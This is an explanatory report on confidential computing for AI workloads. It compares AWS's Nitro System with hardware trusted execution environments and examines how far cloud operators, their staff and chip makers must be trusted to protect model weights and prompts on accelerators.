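# Confidential computing for AI accelerators and the trust it requires from cloud operators

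## What confidential computing protects, and from whom

Confidential computing uses hardware and firmware to keep outsiders from reading data while a computer is processing it. Firmware is the low-level software, stored inside a device, that starts and controls the device. Companies use confidential computing mainly to run sensitive work on machines that belong to someone else, as many AI companies do.

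A company that has trained a language model and wants to sell access to it might rent servers from a cloud operator, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which owns and runs the data centre. The servers contain AI accelerators, which are chips built for machine-learning arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The company copies the model's secret weights, the numbers that training produced, onto the servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Customers then send prompts, which may contain patient records or unreleased source code. The cloud operator can open, reprogram and switch off the machines that hold both the company's and its customers' secrets.

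### Data at rest, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group of chip makers, cloud operators and software firms. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) sorts data into three states: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use while a processor is working on it.

Encryption protects data well in storage and in transit. The company can encrypt the weights before uploading them and keep the key, and prompts can travel over the same kind of encrypted connection that protects online banking. But an ordinary chip cannot do useful arithmetic on data encrypted this way, so the server has to decrypt the weights and prompts before using them. Homomorphic encryption does allow computation on encrypted data, but the Consortium rates its speed as low, and it cannot by itself show that the server ran the right program.

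Inference (running a trained model) therefore exposes a lot of data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the prompt, the generated text, the weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. Without special protection, all of these are plaintext in the server's main memory and on the link to the accelerator. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that fine-tuning and other later training need the same protection as inference.

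### The parts of a rented machine

A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine rather than a whole server. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, with its own operating system and share of the memory. Software called the hypervisor divides the physical server into these virtual machines and keeps them apart. As AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains, a virtual machine runs most of its instructions directly on the processor. When it attempts a privileged instruction, such as changing one of the processor's control registers, the processor hands control to the hypervisor, which imitates a permitted result and resumes the virtual machine.

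According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer from the vendor Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a conventional hypervisor can read and write any region of memory, decide which physical memory is assigned to each virtual machine, and pause, copy or move a virtual machine at will. Whoever controls the hypervisor can dump a customer's memory to a file and search it for keys or model weights.

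An attacker can also reach data in memory through devices. Network cards, disks and accelerators connect to the processor over PCIe, the standard high-speed link inside a server, and they commonly use direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write main memory without involving the processor. Bypassing the processor makes DMA fast but also risky, because a compromised device can copy anything in main memory unless hardware limits the addresses it can reach.

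A data-centre GPU has its own memory, separate from the server's. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, notes that code and data must be in plaintext there for the GPU to work on them. Protecting a model therefore means guarding main memory, the PCIe link, the accelerator's memory and, where several accelerators share the work, the links between them.

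Memory encryption alone protects data from a thief who removes a memory module, but not from the hypervisor. An engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Software running on the processor reads through the same engine, so a hypervisor with access to a customer's memory still sees plaintext. To prevent this, the processor has to give each virtual machine its own key and use that key only for that machine's memory accesses.

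To check that a remote machine has these protections switched on, a customer usually relies on a root of trust, which is a key or component that everyone assumes is trustworthy. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a chain that starts from a key fused into the chip, in which each layer of software verifies the next. As the machine starts, it records measurements, which are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of its software and firmware. Attestation is a signed statement of those measurements that the customer can check remotely.

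The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold: hardware, firmware, software, and the people who write the firmware and guard the signing keys. One flaw in any part can defeat the protection. Engineers therefore try to keep the base small, but Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, caution against ranking two designs by size alone. Who controls each part also matters a good deal.

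### The possible adversaries

Cloud operators have always had to plan for attacks by one customer on another that shares the same server. The attacker might exploit a hypervisor bug to break out of its own virtual machine, or use a side channel to infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or the state of a shared cache. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how operators run language models, lists such malicious customers among its main threats, along with rogue administrators.

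On a conventional server, an administrator with root access to the host can read every customer's memory without breaking in. Operators respond with background checks, access logs and approval rules. AWS, for example, traces each staff action to a named person and requires several people to approve sensitive operations. Asad and colleagues class such controls as administrative rather than cryptographic. The controls make abuse riskier for the abuser but leave the memory just as readable.

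An engineer who can change the software is harder to stop. The lack of a command for reading customer memory in today's tools offers little protection if the engineer can add one in the next hypervisor or firmware update. The main defences are code review and signing, both of which the engineer's employer runs.

A technician with physical access can remove memory modules, plug in a hostile device, or fit an interposer, which sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic.

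Another possible threat is the cloud operator itself, acting as a company, whether by choice or because a court or government orders it to. Rules that bind individual employees do not bind the operator, which wrote them and can change them. AWS writes that its administrative interfaces protect data from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". This is sound insofar as staff cannot hand over data that no tool lets them read, but it would not cover an order to build such a tool, because the operator controls the software the tool would be part of.

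People who follow AI security have argued about whether it is reasonable for an AI company to worry that its cloud provider might steal its model weights. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the premise that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to protect weights against corporate espionage teams. Habryka, who wrote the post, read that promise as covering teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He guessed there was something like a 6% chance that one of the three would think it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights within the next year. An Anthropic employee replied that the scenario lay outside the policy's scope, and doubted that executives would approve such a theft "at least until/unless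 AI capabilities are far beyond today's". Another critic thought the damage from getting caught would far exceed any gain.

The 6% is one person's guess, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy; version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. But the dispute exposed an ambiguity about whether a cloud operator's staff were "insiders", against whom Anthropic promised less protection, or outsiders, against whom it promised more. A company that rents its accelerators has to settle that question before it can say whether a protection is enough.

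### Two meanings of the term

AWS's security blog post *Confidential computing* defines the term as the use of specialised hardware and its firmware to protect customers' code and data "during processing from outside access". It describes two dimensions, the first of which is protection from the cloud operator. AWS calls this the more important dimension and the one customers ask about most. The second is protection from the customer's own side, for customers that want to keep their most sensitive data away from their own administrators or work on shared data with a partner they do not fully trust.

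AWS uses its Nitro System to protect customers' data from AWS itself, the cloud operator. The system combines separate control cards, a security chip and a minimal hypervisor, and underlies all modern AWS servers. AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, sealed virtual machines that a customer splits off from its main one to protect data from its own staff. Since 2025 AWS has also supported attestation of ordinary virtual machines, and its *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how customers can configure these to shut out their own administrators.

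The Consortium defines confidential computing more narrowly, as protecting data in use by "performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a workload even from the machine's hypervisor, usually by encrypting the workload's memory. Microsoft, a founding member of the Consortium, bases its cloud offering on this definition, and NVIDIA's white paper repeats it.

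AWS defines confidential computing by its goal, and every virtual machine on a Nitro server already meets that definition with no change to the customer's code. The company's product page calls it "always on". The Consortium defines confidential computing by its mechanism, which requires that the customer also be able to get a signed statement from hardware. Under that definition, the customer may be able to shut out even the infrastructure's owner.

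Researchers have not settled whether Nitro Enclaves count as a TEE. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) includes them because the field generally does, but concedes that the Nitro hardware's role in protecting them is unclear. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of the large clouds, excludes them because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider, so a customer who distrusts the provider has nobody else to rely on.

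### Removing access or encrypting against it

Two engineering strategies underlie the two definitions. AWS's strategy is to remove every mechanism through which staff could reach customer data. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a virtual machine on it. Staff with the highest privileges can do maintenance only through the administrative API, a fixed set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The hypervisor stays inside the trusted computing base, and AWS has been concentrating trust there. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new part of the hypervisor, available on servers with the company's Graviton5 processors, as "the sole system component that mediates access to customer data".

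TEE designers assume that the hypervisor is hostile. AMD's and Intel's TEEs, SEV-SNP and TDX, encrypt the memory of a confidential VM (a virtual machine inside a TEE) with a key that the hypervisor never holds. SEV-SNP also detects attempts to alter that memory or replace it with old contents. The hypervisor still schedules the VM and can shut it down, because encryption cannot stop an operator from turning off the machine.

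| Adversary | Nitro System | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | AWS's hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart | The processor keeps them apart, even if the other customer seizes the hypervisor; some side channels remain |
| Administrator with valid credentials | No login exists, and no administrative command returns customer data | Full control of the hypervisor yields only encrypted memory |
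| Engineer who can change the software | The customer relies on AWS's internal checks on its engineers | The customer need not trust the hypervisor's engineers, but must trust the chip maker's |
| Technician with physical access | Memory encryption on newer processors, plus data-centre access rules | Memory encryption; invasive attacks on running hardware fall outside the design |
| Cloud operator as a company | The customer must trust it | The customer need not trust it as owner of the hypervisor, but must trust it as keeper of the hardware |

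An ordinary Nitro virtual machine and a TEE differ most in how well they protect against an engineer who can change the software. If AWS shipped a malicious hypervisor, it could read the memory of an ordinary Nitro virtual machine, but not memory protected by a sound TEE. AWS says that separate teams run its access controls and its monitoring, so that no individual or group could subvert them. That separation may well stop a rogue employee, but it cannot stop the company itself from deciding to ship such a hypervisor.

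TEEs look weaker against physical attacks than their reputation suggests. In 2022 the Consortium listed monitoring of the memory bus among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should address. Four years later, Asad and colleagues place memory-bus interposers outside SEV-SNP's threat model and note that researchers have since built practical attacks of this kind. In most clouds the same company runs the hypervisor and controls the building, so a customer who uses a TEE to avoid trusting the operator's hypervisor still has to trust the operator with physical security.

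A TEE also makes the customer depend on the chip maker. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". Because one company holds the keys (AMD, for example) and another holds the machine, stealing the data would require either a flaw or the cooperation of both companies. Existing services do not always maintain this separation. Eisoldt and colleagues found that AWS, Microsoft and Google all kept control over critical parts of the software that their confidential VMs depend on. In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, AWS engineer Wilson (2026) says that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

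The Nitro strategy has a practical advantage for AI because it does not depend on the accelerator. AWS says its ban on operator access extends to data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU. A TEE on the main processor protects only that processor and its memory, so the accelerator's maker has to build protection for the accelerator itself.

AWS launched Nitro in 2017. In 2018 researchers published Graviton, a design for a TEE on GPUs (unrelated to AWS's processors of the same name). They could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them. HIX followed in 2019 but left the PCIe link and the GPU's memory open to hardware attacks. NVIDIA released the first commercial GPU TEE with its Hopper GPUs. Its GPU Confidential Computing mode (GPU-CC) works only with a confidential VM on an AMD or Intel processor, so a customer has to trust two chip makers.

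## How the Nitro System keeps cloud staff out of customer memory

Most of what the public knows about the inside of a Nitro server comes from AWS. Its main account is the whitepaper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*, which was published in 2022 and whose current revision is from February 2024 (AWS, 2024). The whitepaper describes how AWS intended the servers to work.

### The administrator's machine in older servers

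A hypervisor on its own is fairly simple software, but a virtual machine also needs a network connection and a disk. Conventional systems supply these through device models, programs that imitate a network card or disk and pass the traffic to the real hardware. According to AWS's virtualization primer, device models usually run on an ordinary operating system inside a special virtual machine that has power over all the others. In Xen, an open-source hypervisor, this privileged machine is called domain 0, or dom0. The early servers of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines (called "instances"), ran a version of Amazon Linux as dom0.

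An administrator can log in to dom0 as on any other Linux computer and, with root access, run Xen's management tool, *xl*. The tool's manual lists a command, dump-core, that writes the memory of a chosen virtual machine to a file without pausing the machine. Other commands save a running machine to disk or send it to another server. Engineers use these commands for debugging and maintenance, but a dishonest administrator could misuse them. The manual covers standard Xen rather than Amazon's version, but any dom0 that controls the hypervisor has this kind of power.

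AWS gradually moved dom0's jobs to separate hardware. According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, the C5 instance type of 2017 was the first to run without dom0. A small hypervisor based on KVM, the virtualization software built into Linux, handled the work that remained on the main processors. AWS wanted lower cost and better performance as well as security. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) reports that Amazon had spent years optimising traditional virtualization "to the limit" before it decided to change the architecture.

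### Nitro Cards

A Nitro server contains at least two computers. The main board, which has Intel, AMD or Graviton processors, runs customers' virtual machines. The other computers are Nitro Cards, which AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes as self-contained devices, each with its own processor and firmware. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs the hardware, and AWS engineers write the firmware. The cards run none of the customer's code, though they usually sit in the same case as the main board, share its power supply and connect to it over PCIe. If a server has several cards, they communicate over a private network that does not pass through the main board.

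The most important card is the Nitro Controller. It is the only gateway between the server and AWS's control plane, the services that send servers commands such as starting a virtual machine or attaching a disk. The Controller also manages the firmware of every other component and stores it on its own encrypted solid-state drive. Other cards handle the customer's virtual network, the disks inside the server, and EBS, Amazon's service for disks accessed over the network.

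These cards do the work that device models did in dom0. Each card can use a standard technique called SR-IOV to appear to the main board as many virtual devices, which the hypervisor assigns to virtual machines. Data then moves between the virtual machine and the card without passing through hypervisor code. The card encrypts data for storage before it leaves the server, and recent network cards also encrypt traffic to other servers with compatible cards. AWS writes that the keys exist in plaintext only in the cards' volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and that neither AWS staff nor customer code on the main board can reach them there.

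The card receives data as plaintext unless the customer's software has already encrypted it. A flaw in the card's firmware could expose customer data even if the hypervisor had none, so the cards belong in the trusted computing base too.

### The Security Chip

AWS rents out some whole servers as "bare metal", without a hypervisor, so the customer controls the main processors directly. On an ordinary server, a customer with that control might be able to rewrite the firmware and leave the altered version in place for the next customer.

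The Nitro Security Chip, which sits on the main board, prevents this. It intercepts every attempt to write to the board's permanent storage or to use the slow internal buses through which software can reprogram firmware. It also sits between the main processor and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on many server boards that can control the machine even when its main processors are off. The Nitro Controller directs the Security Chip. On servers that do run a hypervisor, the chip is a second barrier if an attacker breaks out of a virtual machine.

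### The hypervisor

The Nitro hypervisor starts and stops virtual machines when the Controller instructs it to, divides the processor cores and memory among them, and assigns them devices, including any accelerators. AWS left out nearly everything else, including network software, a general-purpose file system and drivers for peripheral devices. The hypervisor has no shell, the program that accepts typed commands, so administrators cannot log in to it.

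According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, the Nitro hypervisor's address space, the range of memory its code can read at any moment, excludes memory allocated to customers. Many other hypervisors include customers' memory in theirs. AWS says the exclusion made the Nitro hypervisor naturally immune to L1 Terminal Fault, a processor flaw that forced other makers to rework their hypervisors. Most instances also have processor cores to themselves while they run, which removes many of the side channels that another customer could exploit. Cheaper "burstable" instances may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears leftover state between turns.

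Keeping customer memory out of the hypervisor's address space guards against bugs, but it would not stop someone who could rewrite the hypervisor, because the hypervisor still assigns physical memory to each virtual machine. On Graviton5 servers, AWS has moved this job to a smaller component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The engine runs beneath the hypervisor and controls the tables that map each virtual machine to physical memory (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*).

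### Secure boot

When a server starts, the Nitro Controller checks its own firmware first and then everything on the main board. AWS describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The Security Chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset, so that they cannot run any code.
2. The Controller starts from its boot ROM, a program fixed permanently in the chip at manufacture. The boot ROM begins a chain in which the Controller measures and verifies its early firmware.
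3. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that guards cryptographic keys, takes part in the next check. If the firmware is unchanged, keys locked in the TPM unlock the data that the Controller needs to continue. If anything has changed, the data stays encrypted and the server goes out of service.
4. The Controller verifies the main board's firmware, including the BIOS, which starts the main processors.
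5. The Controller tells the Security Chip to release the main processors and the BMC.
6. On a server that will host virtual machines, the main board boots from a read-only drive that the Controller presents over PCIe. The drive holds a signed copy of the hypervisor.

A mistake in the boot ROM would be especially serious because every later check depends on the ROM and AWS cannot patch it. AWS says it has applied formal methods to this part of the design, using mathematics to check code against a specification.

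AWS's documents differ on which component is the root of trust. The whitepaper names the Nitro Controller and describes the Security Chip as extending the Controller's authority to the main board. Wilson's 2026 slides name the Security Chip instead. The Controller is the better candidate because the whitepaper is much more detailed, and in the boot sequence it describes, the Security Chip acts on the Controller's instructions.

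Secure boot catches firmware that someone has altered without AWS's approval. But firmware that AWS has signed will pass, whatever it does.

### How AWS signs and deploys updates

AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes how a code change reaches a running server. An engineer proposes a change, and at least one other team member or stakeholder reviews it. A second reviewer comes from a programme of engineers with long EC2 experience. Significant changes also go through security reviews by the EC2 engineers and by a separate AWS security team. A central build service then runs automated checks, which AWS says nobody can bypass, and stops the process if a test fails.

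The signing key is used only after these steps. AWS says that only the automated pipeline can access the private key, and that the pipeline logs every use. A separate deployment system then sends the signed software to one group of data centres after another, and automatically reverses an update if servers behave oddly.

Servers can take these updates while customers' virtual machines are running. AWS can replace the firmware on each Nitro Card independently, and can swap the entire hypervisor in place with an effect on performance that it calls nearly imperceptible. AWS can therefore fix a serious security flaw across its servers without waiting for customers to restart, but a customer may see no interruption when the software underneath its virtual machine changes.

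The process is a serious obstacle for a single dishonest engineer, who would have to get malicious code past two reviewers or disguise it as an innocent mistake. The code would also leave a record in the review system and the signing log. How well the process works in practice depends on how carefully the reviewers read the code, which cannot be judged from a written procedure.

### The path of an administrative command

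Staff cannot log in to Nitro servers, so they have to manage them through the administrative API. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) gives the most detailed public account of how a command travels. The report is the German edition of a design review that AWS commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, and it relies on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS documents.

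An administrator first needs a bearer token, a digital pass presented with each request. A token service issues it based on the administrator's identity and permissions, which link a group of staff to particular commands and a particular group of servers. The token works only for the resources named in it and soon expires, so a stolen one has limited use. AWS keeps the permission rules in the token service's code, and changes to them must go through the same kind of peer review as changes to other software.

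The administrator's request has to pass through the Nitro Controller, since the server has no other connection to the control plane. The connection is encrypted, and the Controller authenticates the caller and checks its permission to use that command. Redford and Kuan add that the server makes its own check before acting, even though other systems have already approved the request. AWS also says it has proved mathematically that no network input can cause a memory-safety error in the code the Controller uses to read these messages. Attackers commonly use such errors to take over a program.

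If the request passes, the Controller carries it out. For virtual machine commands, such as stopping one, the Controller sends an instruction to the hypervisor over a private PCIe channel. The system records every attempt, including failed ones, in a dedicated log that the Nitro development team runs. Monitoring software searches the log for suspicious patterns, and quotas limit how many servers one person can affect.

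According to Redford and Kuan, AWS designed the API so that staff cannot run arbitrary commands, put a special software version on a customer's instance, or move its data or memory elsewhere. There is also no emergency procedure for overriding the protections. Nitro therefore has no equivalent of Xen's dump-core and migrate commands. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the system has no equivalent of a "root" user. A malicious administrator could still disrupt service, but the reviewers compare the likely damage to that of a minor hardware failure.

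AWS admits that this design occasionally leaves its engineers unable to investigate a subtle fault on the affected server. At the customer's request, they work with the customer to reproduce the fault on special debugging hardware outside production. Someone could try to slip that hardware into a production rack, but Redford and Kuan report that each Nitro component has an identity tied to either a production or a non-production environment, and that controls prevent anyone from moving it to the other.

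### Passive communications

AWS also limits which components may initiate communication. Under its *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller, and the Controller waits for commands from the control plane. Each replies to requests but never opens an outbound connection. The control plane even has to regularly request performance figures and API logs from the Controller, whereas an ordinary server might send them unprompted.

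Healthy components never initiate outbound communication, so AWS can treat any attempt as a sign of a bug or an intrusion. An attacker who escaped from a virtual machine and took over the hypervisor would next try to contact a Nitro Card, because the hypervisor has no network software. AWS says the system would very probably detect the attempt, block it and alert staff. An attacker who reached a card would face the same risk of being detected and blocked when trying to get beyond it.

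The passive communications rule is less helpful against data hidden in normal traffic. The network and storage cards constantly send customers' data out of the server, and the Controller sends out replies to routine requests. The sender and receiver of each control message both check that its contents have the expected form, which makes hiding data harder, but a well-formed message can still carry a secret. AWS also defines what counts as normal, so the rule offers more protection against an intruder than against whoever controls the firmware.

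### Attaching an encrypted disk

The whitepaper's worked example, AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, describes a customer attaching an encrypted EBS disk to a running virtual machine. A data key encrypts the disk's contents. AWS stores that key with the disk, but only in encrypted form, and decrypting it requires a second key that exists only inside AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). Anyone with the plaintext data key and a copy of the disk could read everything on it.

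| Step | What happens | Where the data key is in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks to attach the disk, and AWS checks that the customer may do so | Nowhere |
| 2 | The EC2 control plane reserves a virtual disk device on the server's storage card | Nowhere |
| 3 | The EBS control plane sends KMS the encrypted data key and the server's public key | Nowhere |
| 4 | KMS checks the customer's authorization and decrypts the data key | Inside KMS |
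| 5 | KMS encrypts the data key again with the server's public key and sends it over an encrypted connection | Nowhere on the network |
| 6 | A Nitro Card in the server decrypts the data key with the matching private key | In that card's volatile memory |
| 7 | The hypervisor assigns the virtual disk device to the virtual machine | Still only in the card |
| 8 | The virtual machine uses the disk, and the card encrypts and decrypts each block | Still only in the card |

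The hypervisor connects the disk without receiving its key, and the services that pass the key along in steps 3 and 5 cannot read it. KMS also requires evidence that the customer recently authorised the Nitro System's request for the key.

Step 5 is secure only if the public key belongs to the right server. The EBS control plane supplies that key, so if an attacker in the control plane could substitute their own, KMS would encrypt the data key for the attacker. AWS describes the public key as the cryptographic identity of an individual production server, but does not explain in its example how KMS confirms that identity.

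Two other AWS guides differ from the whitepaper. *How Amazon EBS encryption works* also places the plaintext key in "the Nitro hardware", but it describes KMS as sending the decrypted key to EC2 and does not mention the second encryption. The key-management guide places the plaintext key "in hypervisor memory". On a Nitro server, that would put the key on the main board, which the whitepaper's design avoids. The guide may be describing older Xen servers, or its wording may be outdated. The whitepaper's account is more detailed and more plausible for Nitro, but customers cannot tell from the documents alone which account is correct.

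If a customer withdraws permission to use its KMS key, an attached disk still works because the Nitro Card already has the data key. The card loses that key only when the customer detaches the disk, so AWS recommends detaching the disk before withdrawing permission.

This procedure protects data on its way to and from the disk. Once a virtual machine has read a file into main memory, the disk key no longer protects the contents. A customer can add an encrypting file system inside the virtual machine, so that the Nitro Card handles only ciphertext.

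### Which servers encrypt their memory

AWS describes memory encryption as an additional defence against physical attacks at the memory interface, such as someone removing a memory module. The first complete Nitro servers did not depend on it to keep staff out of customer memory, and it is still not the main barrier on most instances.

AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists the processors that provide it:

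| Processor | Memory encryption | Key for each instance? |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton2 and later | Always on | AWS does not describe one |
| Intel Xeon from Ice Lake on | Total Memory Encryption | AWS does not describe one |
| AMD EPYC from Milan on | Secure Memory Encryption | AWS does not describe one |
| Some AMD instances with SEV-SNP enabled | SEV-SNP | Yes |

AWS mentions an instance-specific encryption key only for SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment. Without such a key, memory encryption does not stop the hypervisor from reading an instance's memory, so on an ordinary Nitro instance, what still keeps staff out is that no command or login lets them read the memory.

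### What a design document is evidence of

AWS's documents are useful evidence partly because their claims are specific enough to test. An auditor with a copy of the hypervisor could check AWS's claim that it has no network software. An auditor with the full list of administrative commands could try each one and see whether it returns customer data, and someone monitoring the control network could watch for a Controller that opens a connection. The claims about the disk key are precise enough to make the conflict with AWS's other guides clear.

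A detailed account also makes it riskier for AWS to lie, because researchers who find a flaw and former AWS engineers can compare the account with what they know. Such an account does little to prevent honest mistakes or outdated information.

The whitepaper cannot show that the server running a particular customer's model matches the design. AWS often describes what it "designed" a component to do, which the component may fail to do in practice. Redford and Kuan examined the design but did not test the built system, so their agreement with AWS's claims does not show that the server matches the design either.

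### What AWS could still change

The greatest power AWS keeps in this design is the ability to sign and deploy new firmware. A modified hypervisor could give itself access to a virtual machine's memory and pass the contents to the Controller. Modified firmware on the Controller could then return them in reply to a request that looked routine. Firmware on a storage card could keep a copy of every data key it received. If AWS's pipeline had signed these versions, secure boot would accept them, and the live-update system could install them while the customer's model was running.

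AWS's normal process would make it hard to deploy a malicious update quietly, because it requires several reviewers and sends updates to many servers in waves. But AWS controls the review rules, the signing pipeline and the deployment policy, and could change all three. The hardware cannot distinguish an update that AWS staff approved under a court order from any other. On Graviton5 servers, Saidi says, the rest of the hypervisor can reach customer data only through the Isolation Engine. A malicious update would then have to replace the Isolation Engine, which is a smaller and more conspicuous target but is also supplied by AWS.

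AWS could also reach customer data without using the hypervisor. Its subsidiary designs the Nitro chips, including the boot ROM that all later checks depend on. AWS also runs KMS, where disk keys appear in plaintext, and the control plane that specifies which server should receive them from KMS. A customer can rely less on KMS for stored data by encrypting its files inside the virtual machine with keys it keeps out of KMS.

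Finally, AWS keeps the machines in its buildings. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, cameras, at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before anyone reaches a data-centre floor, and regular audits of who has entered. These measures restrict individual technicians, but AWS decides whom to let in.

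## What AWS promises for AI accelerators on Nitro servers

AWS has described in detail how it keeps staff out of a Nitro server's main memory. But most of a large AI model's computation runs on accelerators, and AWS has published much less about what protects data after it moves from main memory to one of these chips.

### The April 2024 statement

AWS makes its main public commitment on accelerators in an April 2024 blog post, *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS*, by its engineers Anthony Liguori and Colm MacCárthaigh. AWS says there that "there is no mechanism for any Amazon employee to access" a customer's Nitro instance, or data that the customer sends to an accelerator or GPU. The commitment covers every Nitro instance. The post names Amazon's own Inferentia and Trainium chips and the P4, P5, G5 and G6 families of GPU instances. These families use NVIDIA's A100, H100, A10G and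 L4 GPUs respectively, according to AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances*.

AWS still makes this promise on its confidential computing page, but now refers to "any AWS operator" instead of any Amazon employee. It doesn't define "operator", so it is hard to tell whether the change matters. Wilson's 2026 slides are broader, ruling out access by "any system or person" and extending the claim to AI accelerators "by design".

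AWS promises to remove staff access rather than encrypt the data, so the promise can cover an old GPU with no security features as easily as a new one.

### Three principles

The same post sets out three principles for secure AI infrastructure:

1. The infrastructure operator must have no ability to access customers' content, including model weights and the data that models process.
2. Customers must be able to load weights and data into the hardware while keeping them out of reach of their own users and software.
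3. Communication between devices must be protected, and all "externally accessible" links between them must be encrypted.

AWS considered the first principle already met by the Nitro System. For the second, it offered Nitro Enclaves with its Key Management Service (KMS), which let customers store encrypted weights and have them decrypted only inside an enclave. At the time, enclaves ran only on the main processors, which AWS acknowledged was a limitation for larger models. It expected to meet the third principle with its next generation of hardware.

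AWS did not define "externally accessible". A cable between two racks seems to qualify, but a link inside a closed server case might not, even though a technician could open the case.

### From storage to main memory

Weights are usually loaded from an encrypted disk. Besides the network disks described earlier, many accelerator instances have fast local drives. A GB200 instance, for example, has three 7.5-terabyte drives. AWS says that a hardware module on the server encrypts these drives with a separate key for each customer and volume. The keys never leave the module, which destroys them when the instance stops. Customers cannot turn this encryption off or supply their own key.

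AWS makes customers responsible for encrypting the connection that carries prompts from their users to the instance, usually with TLS, the protocol that secures websites. The customer's software then decrypts the prompts inside the virtual machine.

Both weights and prompts are now in main memory, and the server's processor determines whether that memory is encrypted. The P5 and G6 servers have AMD processors of a generation that AWS lists as encrypting memory, and the Trainium2 servers have Intel processors that also encrypt it. The P4 and G5 servers, two of the four GPU families named in the 2024 promise, have older processors that are not on AWS's list, so they have no documented memory encryption. NVIDIA's Grace, the main processor in GB200 servers, is not on the list either.

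None of the accelerator instances in AWS's specifications supports SEV-SNP, so even where these servers encrypt main memory, the main safeguard against AWS staff is still that they have no means of access.

### From main memory to the accelerator

On most servers, the weights and prompts next cross a PCIe link to the accelerator. AWS does not say in its public documentation whether they are encrypted on the way. Its promise that staff cannot access data sent to an accelerator covers this link, but the promise depends on staff having no route to the data.

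How easily a technician could tap the link depends on the hardware. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes a common Trainium3 rack that has 16 trays with two accelerators each and two separate trays for the main processors, so data must leave the main processor's tray to reach an accelerator. A GB200 server is more compact. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* describes a module that holds one Grace processor and two GPUs, connected by a short link called NVLink-C2C. This link should be much harder to tap.

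The accelerator then stores the data in its own memory. Gu and colleagues noted that NVIDIA GPUs need plaintext there to compute, and AWS has not documented any encryption of Trainium's memory. Both chips' memory sits inside the chip package, so a thief could not simply unplug it like an ordinary memory module. That offers some physical protection, but customers have no key that would keep AWS's own software out.

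### Between chips

The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so the chips working on them constantly exchange intermediate results computed from the prompts. During training, the chips also exchange information used to update the weights.

Trainium chips exchange this data over NeuronLink, Amazon's own connection. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* describes 16 Trainium2 chips in one instance, or 64 across four instances in a larger machine called an UltraServer. Patel and colleagues report that this machine fills two racks and that cables connect its four parts. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* describes up to 144 Trainium3 chips connected through a switch. According to Patel and colleagues, these links are PCIe lanes, which run through separate switch trays in the versions with switches.

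NVIDIA's equivalent is NVLink. A GB200 instance has four GPUs, but an UltraServer connects up to 72, so NVLink traffic has to cross between as many as 18 instances.

AWS does not mention encryption of NeuronLink on either Trainium page, though it does advertise encryption of Trainium2's network traffic on that chip's page. In the 2024 post, AWS wrote that Trainium2 and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, neither of which was available on AWS yet, would both offer "secure communications between devices". It did not say whether Trainium2 would do this by encrypting NeuronLink.

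In a joint announcement with NVIDIA, Amazon (2024) said that the GB200 "allows inline encryption of the NVLink connections between GPUs". This describes what the chip can do, but AWS's current page on its GB200 and GB300 servers doesn't mention NVLink encryption, so customers cannot tell from it whether AWS has switched the feature on.

If these links are unencrypted, the cables between Trainium2 racks seem to fit poorly with AWS's third principle. AWS could argue that the cables are not externally accessible because they are inside a guarded building, but the principle would then depend on AWS's control of its own technicians.

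### Between servers

For jobs that span more than one server or UltraServer, AWS uses a network interface called the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). AWS's *Data protection* explains that applications using EFA communicate directly with the device and bypass the operating system's kernel. This makes EFA fast enough for training across thousands of chips.

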